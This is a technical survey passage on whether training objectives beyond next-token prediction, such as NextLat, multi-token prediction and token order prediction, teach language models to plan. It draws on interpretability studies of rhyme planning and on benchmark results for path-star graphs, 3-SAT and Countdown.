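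Teoh and colleagues' own method, next-latent prediction (NextLat), trains a small network $g$ to predict the next hidden state from the current one and the true next token: $\hat z_{t+1} = g(z_t, x_{t+1})$. To look further ahead, they feed the prediction back into $g$ together with the following true token. With a horizon of $d$ steps, the loss at each position is

$$L = -\log p(x_{t+1}\mid z_t) + \frac{\lambda_z}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} S\big(\mathrm{sg}[z_{t+i}],\,\hat z_{t+i}\big) + \frac{\lambda_{KL}}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid \mathrm{sg}[z_{t+i}])\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat z_{t+i})\big).$$

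The term with $S$ measures the distance between the true and predicted hidden states. It grows quadratically with small errors and linearly with large ones. The $D_{KL}$ term compares the next-token probabilities that the two states produce, with the output layer frozen. Gradients from both terms flow through $g$ into $z_t$ and then into the trunk.

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats the later hidden state as a fixed target. Without it, training could lower the loss by making the later states easier to predict, in the extreme case by making them all alike. The next-token loss already discourages this. Still, when Teoh and colleagues removed the stop-gradient in a test on short stories, the prediction losses fell slightly but the hidden states became no better at predicting later tokens.

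The network $g$ has three layers and no attention. If $g$ could look up earlier positions, $z_t$ would no longer have to summarise them, which is also why Ahn and colleagues restrict Fetch. For larger models, Teoh and colleagues suggest letting $g$ attend to only the last few hidden states, which would then together form the belief state. Developers drop $g$ after training. With a horizon of one step, NextLat trained as fast as NTP, while parallel MTP was 9% slower. With eight steps, NextLat and parallel MTP were both about 45% slower than NTP, and JTP was 35% slower.

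LightMTP, by Czinczoll and colleagues, also uses the model's own later states as targets, but its head doesn't receive the tokens in between. The head has to forecast from $z_t$ alone, so it can't use the lookup shortcut. However, its forecasts are subject to the same averaging as FSP's learned summary, and the method doesn't guarantee a belief state.

The table below compares what each objective requires of $z_t$ at the square, assuming training fully achieves that objective. "Earlier text" means that the predicting module can use attention to search earlier positions.

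| Objective | Target | The module also receives | What $z_t$ must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | Next token | Nothing | Even odds for mill and church |
| Parallel MTP | Each later token separately | Earlier text | At most, the odds for each later stop |
| DeepSeek-V3's module | Token after next | Earlier text, true next token | No more than for NTP |
| MuToR | One token at a random offset | Earlier text, at every layer | No more than for NTP |
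| JTP | Several tokens jointly | True tokens in between | Both roads, up to the horizon |
| TOP | Order of next appearances | Nothing | Odds for later stops, mostly the nearest |
| FSP, handcrafted | Tokens in a window | Earlier text | At most, the odds that each stop appears |
| FSP, learned | Reverse model's hidden state | Earlier text | At most, an average of the two routes' summaries |
| BST | Both ends of a gap | True ending | Both roads to the end |
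| NextLat | Next hidden state | True next token | Both roads to the end |

### The belief-state theorem

NextLat's entry in the table rests on a theorem. Teoh and colleagues assume that training meets two conditions:

1. The hidden state $z_t$ gives the true probabilities of the next token.
2. The hidden state $z_t$ and the next token together give the true next hidden state.

They prove that every $z_t$ is then a belief state, even if NextLat trains with a horizon of only one step. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. At the last position before the end, only one token remains, and by the first condition the hidden state predicts it as well as the whole past could. Now suppose the hidden state at some later position is a belief state, and consider the hidden state just before it. By the first condition, this earlier state gives the correct probability of each possible next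 token. By the second, it also gives the hidden state that would follow each token, which in turn gives the correct probabilities for everything afterwards. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct probability of every possible continuation, so the earlier state is a belief state too. Repeating this step extends the result back to the beginning of the text.

In the taxi text, the hidden state at the mill must contain "bridge", because that is the next token. $g$ has to produce this state from the state at the square and the word "mill", so the state at the square must already link the mill to the bridge. For the same reason, it must link the church to the market. The state at the gate must then contain enough to produce the state at the square, and so on.

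The theorem applies only when training meets its conditions exactly, and real training can meet them only approximately. In NextLat's largest runs, the error in predicting the next hidden state rose towards the end of training, and several attempted fixes failed. Token forecasts made with $g$ kept improving, so Teoh and colleagues suspect that the scale or geometry of the hidden states changed. A true belief state may also be too large for a fixed-size vector. For example, if a later chapter could quote any sentence from an earlier one, the hidden state would need to store the whole earlier chapter.

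Even a perfect belief state need not contain a plan. It is defined only by the information it contains, so a complete copy of the past text would qualify, even with no route worked out. NextLat requires more than a copy, since $g$ and the output layer must be able to use the information. But in reinforcement learning, where belief states have long been used, a planner starts from the belief state and still has to compare the results of different actions. A summary with enough information to predict the ride perfectly can include both roads and their probabilities without any search for the better road.

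If the text names the station, the hidden state at the square must give "church" a high probability, so it must contain the result of finding the route. But the first condition, perfect next-token prediction, is enough on its own to require this. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that predicting hidden states makes the correct turn easier to learn. It also doesn't show whether the model compares the two roads. The network $g$ could help with the comparison by computing what follows from "mill" and from "church" in turn, but the finished model runs without $g$, so any comparison would have to happen inside the trunk.

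## Do models trained only on the next token already look ahead?

Supporters of multi-token prediction (MTP) claim that the auxiliary loss adds something, which depends on what models already learn from next-token prediction (NTP) alone. Models trained only on NTP do prepare for later text, but how much they do so, and whether it amounts to planning, varies with model size and task.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

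NTP doesn't train a hidden state for the next token alone. When the taxi reaches the square, attention lets the network read the hidden states it computed at the depot and the gate. If the network then predicts the wrong turn, the error flows back through attention and changes what the network computes at the gate. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this down by giving each position $i$ its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

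$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while those with $j > i$ change the computation there to help a later prediction.

Suppose a probe finds information about the harbour in the hidden state at the gate. Wu and colleagues describe two possible explanations, and the probe would give the same result under either. In pre-caching, the network computes features for later use even though they don't help the present prediction. With breadcrumbs, the network computes only features that help the present prediction, and these happen to help later too.

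### Cutting off the later losses

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms with $j > i$, which they call myopic training. Each position can still read earlier hidden states, but its error can no longer change how the network computes them. The parameters $\tilde\theta$ of a fully trained myopic model satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta),$$

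where the last argument governs the computation at position $i$ and the others govern the computation at earlier positions. The myopia gap is the amount by which the best myopic model's loss exceeds that of the best ordinary model. A large gap means that good predictions require pre-caching, and a small one means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The correct output is

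$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

The model only has to repeat the current number when the switch is off, but when it is on, the model must add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. A network that computes each sine as its number arrives can add up ten stored values, whereas one that waits until the sum is needed has to compute all ten sines at once. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, so the network can learn to compute it early only from the loss on later outputs.

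For $p = 0.1$, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a normalised loss of 0.016 and a myopic one reached 0.97. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. For $p = 0.01$, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, yet the ordinary model reached 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. Linear probes also found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's first layer. Standard training can therefore produce pre-caching, even when the cached value is rarely needed.

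Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks with GPT-2's smallest architecture (124 million parameters) to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model was right 26% of the time. Both were almost always right when the first number had three digits or fewer. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, which carry no information but give the network more positions at which to compute. On pairs of five-digit numbers, padding to ten digits instead of five lowered the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%, while the ordinary model's accuracy rose to 99%.

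In ordinary language the gap was small. Wu and colleagues trained the same GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million stretches of web text, each 64 tokens long:

| Model | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 94% of that benefit. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to make only present predictions while reading the ordinary model's frozen hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens had reduced the ordinary model's present accuracy very little. They concluded that small language models rely mostly on breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also help predict later ones.

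Wu and colleagues then tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken too much data, so they started from the published models, which already had ordinary next-token training. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well a model recovers when training stops supporting computations it already relies on. Stretches of 64 tokens also leave little room for long-range preparation. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

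A small myopia gap doesn't rule out planning, either. In the accountant example, settling on the noun early helps the model choose "an", the next token, so myopic training would also encourage it. The myopia gap measures only computation that doesn't help with the current output, so it can miss a plan that affects that output. Researchers need causal interventions to find plans.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

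Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known experiment of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". They approximated part of the model with a more readable network of 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. They then traced which features led the model to end the second line with "rabbit".

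Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the intervention changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

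They also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", trying each position in the prompt in turn. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

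This meets the strict definition of planning, because a representation of a later word affected both that word and the words leading up to it. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after next-token pre-training, so the experiment can't show that pre-training alone produced the plan.

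### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) addressed that doubt in *What's the plan?* by testing 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions without instruction tuning. They averaged the hidden states for lines ending in a target rhyme, such as "pain", subtracted the average for lines ending in another, such as "sick", and added the difference at a single token at the end of a couplet's first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the target rhyme about as often as the model's couplets rhymed without the intervention.

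To check the words leading up to the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. For example, they tested whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" would write "trick". All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under the intervention led to the new rhyme at similar rates. The effects were stronger in larger and instruction-tuned models, but the base models showed them too. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

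Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion with Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the accountant task, the two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was correct. Removing the features for the planned noun made the successful models worse at choosing "an". Models below 14 billion parameters could often work out that one dog was left, but still write "there are 1 dog" because they didn't use that answer when choosing the verb.

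Hanna and Ameisen could make the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switch a couplet to a new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. These models mostly seemed to start the second line without a plan and look back to the first line for the rhyme when they neared the end.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line's own words could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to push the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a modest contribution from the words in between. However, the vectors that Maar and colleagues added contain every average difference between two sets of prompts. In a version of their experiment with questions, the vector for steering towards "heart" instead of "eye" shifted all 23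 models from "an" to "a". That vector could make "a" more likely directly, without any plan for the noun.

Researchers also disagree about where small models store the rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no usable plan at the line break. In one version of the test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected a word at the line break. It became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and copied the whole hidden state at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could easily explain.

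That result rules out a strong effect at the line break in this model, but the rhyme could still influence the line from elsewhere. Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme in every model they tested by intervening on the last word of the first line, whereas intervening at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Later positions can attend directly to the last word, bypassing the line break. Ma and Rui found that as models in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families get larger, the coming rhyme becomes easier to decode at the line break relative to the next position. Larger models may therefore move the rhyme forward to the line break, although Ma and Rui's interventions showed that some of them still don't use it from there.

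### How many steps can a model learn to plan?

Finding a route requires a chain of dependent steps, whereas a rhyme may require a model to settle on only one word. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a chain models can discover when training shows them only the final answer. The task used path-star graphs with 2 to 10 arms. The model reads the connections in random order, along with the centre and the target, and must immediately name the first node on the route. It can't use the Clever Hans shortcut because it never sees or writes the rest of the route.

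The taxi's map, with two roads of three stops each, is among the easiest graphs that Xu and colleagues include. If each road had only two stops, the model could just name the place next to the target, without searching further. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth so that it couldn't learn short routes first and build up to longer ones. They corrected accuracy for guessing and counted a depth as learned if the model clearly beat chance for at least one number of roads.

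| Model | Training examples per graph type | Greatest depth learned |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |

GPT-4o was almost perfect on most graphs of depth five but no better than guessing at depth six. Widening the small transformer or giving it up to 32 layers didn't get it past depth three. In training, models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which amounts to guessing a path. They then either learned the complete method quite suddenly or, in the small transformer's case, memorised the training graphs.

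The larger models had far fewer examples, so the table can't show how much size alone matters. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. With three worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off, it reached depth seven, which is a lower bound on what training might achieve.

Models could carry out longer searches than they could learn from direct training. After training on depth five alone, Qwen 3-32B still beat chance at depth eight. GPT-4o reached depth eight or nine (the paper's summary and detailed results differ). Yet the models Xu and colleagues trained directly on depths six to eight never beat chance. When a trained model failed on a deeper graph, it often named a node on the correct arm but farther out than the correct first step. This is the error one would expect from a model that works backwards from the target and runs out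 of steps.

More detailed supervision removed most of the difficulty. The large models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the route backwards solved graphs of depth 20 after about 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer to write out the steps, then removed the steps one at a time. It ended up solving two-armed graphs of depth six without writing out any steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained only on final answers. They also cite Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps ahead from a mixture of easy and hard graphs. The maximum depth these models learn to search therefore depends much more on how training presents the problem than on what the network can represent.

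### What an auxiliary loss would have to add

Next-token models can already plan a rhyme or a short route, so supporters of MTP need to show that a model trained with the extra loss plans further than a matched model without it, or learns to plan at a smaller size or from less data. The extra loss seems most likely to help a model learn to plan in the first place. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because even if the model fails to predict "an", it sees the word in the training text before it has to predict "accountant". An MTP head that has to forecast "accountant" without seeing "an" would restore that pressure, as with the verb in Hölderlin's line, but the next-token head would still have to learn to use the forecast.

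On path-star graphs, multi-token prediction (MTP) can help only if the training text includes more of the route than its first node. That longer text also supplies some of the intermediate supervision that Xu and colleagues withheld. A fair test would therefore compare MTP with next-token prediction (NTP) on the same full routes, where NTP models can learn the Clever Hans shortcut, and with NTP on a mixture of short and long routes. If NTP on the mixture works as well as MTP, the benefit comes from making the search easier to learn, and MTP is only one way to do that.

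## Do the objectives help on tasks that require looking ahead?

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task so that a model has to look ahead exactly once. Models trained by next-token prediction (NTP) fail at that step, while models trained to predict later tokens often succeed. This is some of the best evidence that training on later tokens teaches planning, but the results depend heavily on the task's setup.

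### One graph by hand

The taxi's map is a small path-star graph, with the square at the centre and two arms of four places each, counting the square. To stop models from memorising the places, researchers give them new random numbers in every example. Suppose the numbers are 7 for the square, then 5, 8 and 2 for the church, market and station, and 3, 9 and 1 for the mill, bridge and harbour. The model reads the edges in random order, then the centre and the end node:

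`5,8 | 3,9 | 7,5 | 9,1 | 8,2 | 7,3 / 7,2 =`

The second number in each edge is the place farther from the centre. The correct answer is 7, 5, 8, 2, and the quickest way to find it is to work backwards from 2. The only edge that ends in 2 starts with 8, and the only edge that ends in 8 starts with 5. Since 5 is next to the centre, 7, it is the first step of the route.

Only the step from 7 to 5 requires looking ahead. For the later steps, teacher forcing allows the Clever Hans shortcut, in which the model is given the correct 5 and can find the edge that starts with 5 and copy the 8. The shortcut doesn't work at the centre, 7, because two edges start with 7.

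### Why next-token training ends in a guess

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut does harm even though it gives correct answers. A model learns it early in training, and the later nodes then produce almost no loss. The model has to learn the backward search from the loss on the first node alone, and that loss doesn't fall when the model has learned only some of the steps. If a search takes four steps and the network could learn any of ten operations for each, there are 10,000 combinations, and all but one do no better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

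A model in this position does best by giving every arm the same probability. It then picks an arm at random and follows it correctly to the end, which is usually the wrong one. With $d$ arms, its accuracy is $1/d$.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found this result in transformers, including a pre-trained GPT-2, and in Mamba, which has a different design. The models fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they were right only about $1/d$ of the time. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

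The networks could represent a solution. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the route backwards from the end node to the centre, which makes every step a simple lookup, even models trained from scratch solved the task.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also removed the shortcut directly with teacherless training, a method that Monea and colleagues had developed to speed up text generation. They replaced the answer in the model's input with copies of a meaningless token, so the model had to predict the whole route from the graph alone. This was so hard that in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs they learned it and solved new examples. A pre-trained GPT-2 learned the later nodes of the route before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working backwards.

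### What a second target changes

In multi-token prediction (MTP) with a horizon of two, the second head at the centre node has to predict node 8 before the model has received node 5. The shortcut can't produce 8 without 5, but the model can find 8 with one lookup back from the end node.

Predicting the second node is therefore an easier version of the search for the first. On arms of five nodes, counting the centre, the first node after the centre is three lookups back from the end, the second is two and the third is one. The fourth is the end node itself, which the model can copy from the question. With a horizon of four, the model is trained at the centre to predict all four nodes, while with NTP it is trained there to predict only the first, which is the hardest.

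The table gives the main results. Arm lengths include the centre, and "labels" are the different numbers available for naming nodes.

| Study | Graph | Training graphs | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2 arms of 5 | 500,000 | 3 | NTP 50%, two-token MTP 100% |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 arms of 5 | 1 million | Unstated | NTP 20%, three-token MTP 100% |
| *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* | 5 arms of 5 | 300,000, with 30 labels | Unstated | NTP 0.1%, four-token MTP 19.5%, TOP 100% |
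| Teoh and colleagues | 2 arms of 10, 5 of 5, 7 of 7 | 200,000, with 100 labels | 5 | NextLat near 100% on all three |

Token order prediction (TOP) ranks upcoming tokens, and next-latent prediction (NextLat) trains a model to predict its own next hidden state. In Teoh and colleagues' experiments, no other method solved all three graphs, though the Belief State Transformer (BST) solved the first two before beginning to fail on the seven-armed graph.

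### Why the results disagree

On graphs with five arms of five nodes, MTP was perfect in one study and no better than guessing in another. Part of the explanation may be the horizon, which *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* varied on four graphs:

| Objective | 3 arms of 3 | 3 arms of 5 | 5 arms of 3 | 5 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
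| Two-token MTP | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Four-token MTP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-style, two tokens | 100% | 32.5% | 100% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek-style, four tokens | 100% | 33.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| TOP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With three arms of five nodes, a horizon of four reaches the end node from the centre and a horizon of two doesn't, which fits the difference between 100% and 59%. But the horizon can't explain every result. On arms of three nodes, a horizon of two reaches the end, yet two-token MTP still performed at chance when there were five arms. Huang and colleagues' three-token MTP solved the largest of these graphs even though its horizon fell one node short of the end.

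The DeepSeek-style modules receive the true intermediate nodes, so they can use the shortcut. This may explain why they failed on the longer arms, but not why they succeeded on the shorter ones. There is only one figure for each setting, so some of these differences could also be due to chance differences between runs. Larger size doesn't explain TOP's success, because the TOP model had 14.2 million parameters, the same as the NTP model and fewer than any of the others.

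NTP's 0.1% on the largest graph is far below the 20% expected from guessing an arm and following it. This model hadn't learned to follow edges reliably on new graphs, so it lacked a more basic skill than the one the task is meant to test. Four-token MTP's 19.5% is about what a model would score by following edges correctly but guessing the first step, so the gap between NTP and MTP on this graph isn't evidence of planning.

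Huang and colleagues also trained on more than three times as many graphs of this size, with a learning rate one thirtieth as high. The number of labels probably matters because a model has to learn to look up every label. A graph with five arms of five nodes has 21 nodes, so each label appears in 70% of the graphs if there are 30 labels, but in 21% if there are 100.

BST and joint multi-token prediction (JTP) did worse in Teoh and colleagues' tests than in the papers that introduced them. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels and the supply of graphs. The earlier papers used 50 labels and new graphs for every training step, whereas Teoh and colleagues reused 200,000 graphs for about 51 passes. Reusing a fixed set of graphs lets a model memorise them. Teoh and colleagues also raised weight decay to 0.1 because this helped the methods that predict several steps ahead,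 while Huang and colleagues used none. A method's success on this task therefore depends partly on how well it copes with limited data.

### A choice at every node

Huang and colleagues replaced the arms with a binary tree to test whether MTP helps only by blocking the shortcut. The shortcut fails on a tree because every stop before the end is a junction. NTP's accuracy stayed at 50% on their two-armed star graphs even when they added more data, but on the trees it improved with more data and with larger models. MTP still did better than NTP in most settings, especially with little data or a small model.

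The result supports Huang and colleagues' view that MTP does more than block the shortcut. But the tree also gives NTP a series of easier searches, because the last choice on the route is one step from the end, the one before it is two steps away, and so on. These easier searches may have improved NTP, and MTP may have helped by adding more of them.

Memorisation also complicates the comparison. Huang and colleagues note that a small tree allows only a finite number of problems, so an NTP model with 10 million parameters, trained on about half a million examples, might memorise them all and score perfectly without searching. They therefore consider the comparison more meaningful when data or model size is limited. But a regulariser would also be likely to help under those conditions.

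### 3-SAT and Countdown

Two other tasks are closer to real problem-solving. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the model has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition is met. Huang and colleagues used seven variables and 45 conditions. Each condition rules out one eighth of the 128 possible assignments, so a random problem of this size has about 0.3 solutions on average. Solvable problems therefore tend to have very few solutions, and a wrong first value often can't be corrected by later choices.

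In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by writing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first equation is useful only if it leaves numbers that can still make 24.

The table shows accuracy by the number of tokens the model predicts from each position, counting the next token. Each figure is an average of three runs.

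| Tokens predicted | 3-SAT, Huang and colleagues | Countdown, Huang and colleagues | Countdown, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 10.4% | 60.3% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 63.2% | |
| 4 | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 5 | 82.8% | 62.8% | 49.7% |
| 6 | 82.0% | 63.2% | |
| 7 | 87.5% | 64.9% | |
| 9 | | | 57.3% |

The 3-SAT gain is the largest on any of these tasks apart from path-star graphs. Teacher forcing may again be part of the reason, because a model given six correct values can find the seventh by checking the conditions, so training on the last values does little to help an NTP model choose the first. However, Huang and colleagues trained a model of 5.3 million parameters for 300 passes over only 50,000 problems, with no weight decay, and measured accuracy at the end. An NTP model could easily overfit with this setup, so some of the gap may come from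 MTP delaying memorisation.

The two Countdown studies both used models with about 85 million parameters but found very different gains from MTP. Predicting five tokens instead of one added 2.5 points in Huang and colleagues' study and 16.6 in Teoh and colleagues' study, so the horizon isn't the main reason for the difference.

One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues trained on a million problems and Teoh and colleagues on only 500,000, so the baseline trained on less data may have had more room to improve. Teoh and colleagues also kept a tenth of the target numbers out of training and tested the models on those, so a model that had learned solutions for particular targets would do badly. Huang and colleagues kept every number below 100, including intermediate results, whereas Teoh and colleagues allowed much larger ones.

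The results may also depend on when each study measured accuracy. Huang and colleagues reported each Countdown model's best score, which usually came early in training. This removes much of the advantage an auxiliary loss would gain by delaying overfitting. If Teoh and colleagues measured accuracy at the end of training, their larger gains could include that advantage.

Finally, Teoh and colleagues inserted eight pause tokens between the problem and its solution, which gave the network extra positions for computation. MTP may have helped the model use these positions for planning. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

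Teoh and colleagues' other results show that performance depends on more than the number of tokens predicted. NextLat reached 54.8% with a horizon of one step and 58.7% with eight, while BST reached 42.3% and JTP at most 55.0%. With a one-step horizon, training on the distance between predicted and actual hidden states was enough to reach 50.7%, while matching only the token probabilities that the two states produce gave 38.2%.

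With the shortest horizons, most arithmetic errors in the models' equations came in the last one, where a model that could no longer reach the target wrote a false equation that ended in the right number. NextLat's last equation was correct 54.8% of the time, against 42.3% for the next best method. This suggests that the weaker models chose their early equations without working out where those would lead.

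### Solving the task without predicting the future

Frydenlund, in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), showed that models can learn the path-star task with teacher forcing if the setting changes. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then looked for small changes that would make ordinary next-token models succeed. The models had eight layers and saw 100 million graphs, all newly generated, and Frydenlund ran each experiment with five random seeds. The original task remained unlearnable in this setting, even with two arms of five nodes. Each of the following changes let models solve at least the smaller graphs:

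- Hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes in the model's input. In the taxi example, a model that can't see 5 has to find 8 by another route.
- Naming a random node on the correct arm in the question instead of always naming the end. If the question names 8, the first step is only one lookup away.
- Mixing graphs of different sizes, so that the model can learn short searches before long ones.
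- Training on trees in which some nodes have two branches, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs.

The second and third changes leave the shortcut fully available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that the changes all break the search into smaller searches that the model can learn separately. The original task prevents this, because the correct earlier nodes turn every smaller search into a lookup.

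According to this explanation, predicting later tokens works for the same reason. Frydenlund also tested a loss that ranks the remaining nodes of the route by how soon they come, much as TOP does, and it made the task learnable. At the centre node, the loss requires searches of every length from the end node, and the shortcut can't solve any of them.

Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, models first had to list each arm's first node together with its end node, in numerical order. They learned to find and order the first nodes but usually couldn't match them to the right ends, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching a first node to its end requires following a single arm, with no choice to make, so the models were failing at a long chain of lookups. Frydenlund concludes that researchers shouldn't use the task to judge new planning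 methods.

That conclusion is only partly convincing. A model that solves the task has computed a consequence several steps away and used it to choose the first step, so it is planning in the sense used here, however it learned to do so. It doesn't need to compare alternatives, because it can trace the correct arm back from its end without considering the other arms. But Frydenlund's results do make it harder to infer what caused a model's success. MTP may solve path-star graphs because it makes the model's searches easier during training, and a next-token model whose searches are made easier in another way can also learn to plan.

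In an online *FAQ* about the original paper, Nagarajan accepts much of this. He expects that mixing graph sizes would make the task solvable, and agrees that the striking failure requires arms that don't branch, whereas language does. He thinks the task shows that NTP can waste supervision already in the data. Even if a model eventually recovers from the shortcut, it may need more data and compute than it would with a better objective.

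Frydenlund's results suggest that these changes can require a lot of data. Naming a random node on the arm worked well when the model trained on new graphs at every step, but in a setting closer to the original, with a fixed set of graphs and 100 labels, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. All of Frydenlund's changes also stopped working as the graphs grew. NextLat solved graphs with seven arms of seven nodes after training on 200,000 fixed graphs with 100 labels, so an auxiliary loss may still need much less data than Frydenlund's changes. To confirm this, researchers would have to train NextLat and a next-token model with Frydenlund's changes on the same fixed graphs.

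## How does the extra loss teach a model to find a path?

Huang and colleagues propose an explanation for why multi-token prediction (MTP) succeeds on path-star graphs. The extra head gives the lower layers something easy to learn, which the upper layers then use to find the route backwards from its end. They prove a version of this for a very small network and look for the same behaviour in a larger one.

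### One graph through two layers

The small network works on graphs with two arms of three nodes, counting the centre. For example, it reads these ten numbers and has to answer 3, 6, 0:

`3,7,6,0,7,2,3,6,0,3`

The first eight numbers are four edges: 3 to 7, 6 to 0, 7 to 2 and 3 to 6. The last two are the end node, 0, and the start node, 3. Only the 6 is hard to predict, because 3 also leads to 7.

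The network is a two-layer disentangled transformer, a simplified design that consists only of attention. It keeps each layer's output in a separate part of the vector at each position. This makes the layers' contributions easier to follow than in an ordinary transformer, which adds the outputs together.

In the solution that Huang and colleagues describe, layer 1 copies into each position the number just before it:

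| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number read | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Number copied in by layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | **6** | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | **0** |

Position 10, where the model chooses its first step, now holds the end node, 0. In layer 2, attention from position 10 matches this 0 to the two other places where 0 appears, positions 4 and 9. A learned penalty rules out position 9, which only marks the destination, so position 10 attends to position 4, retrieves the 6 that layer 1 copied there, and outputs 6. Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning.

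### Why the extra head helps

Let $Z$ be the list of numbers, $S^{[1]}$ and $S^{[2]}$ the attention weights of the two layers, and the subscript 10 the row for the last position. The scores for the next node and for the one after it are

$$f_1 = S^{[2]}_{10}\,S^{[1]}Z, \qquad f_2 = S^{[1]}_{10}\,Z.$$

The extra head computes $f_2$, which doesn't involve layer 2, so the head's loss trains layer 1 directly, whatever state layer 2 is in. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The head's target is the end node, which is always one place back, so layer 1 quickly learns to copy the preceding number. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match identical numbers.

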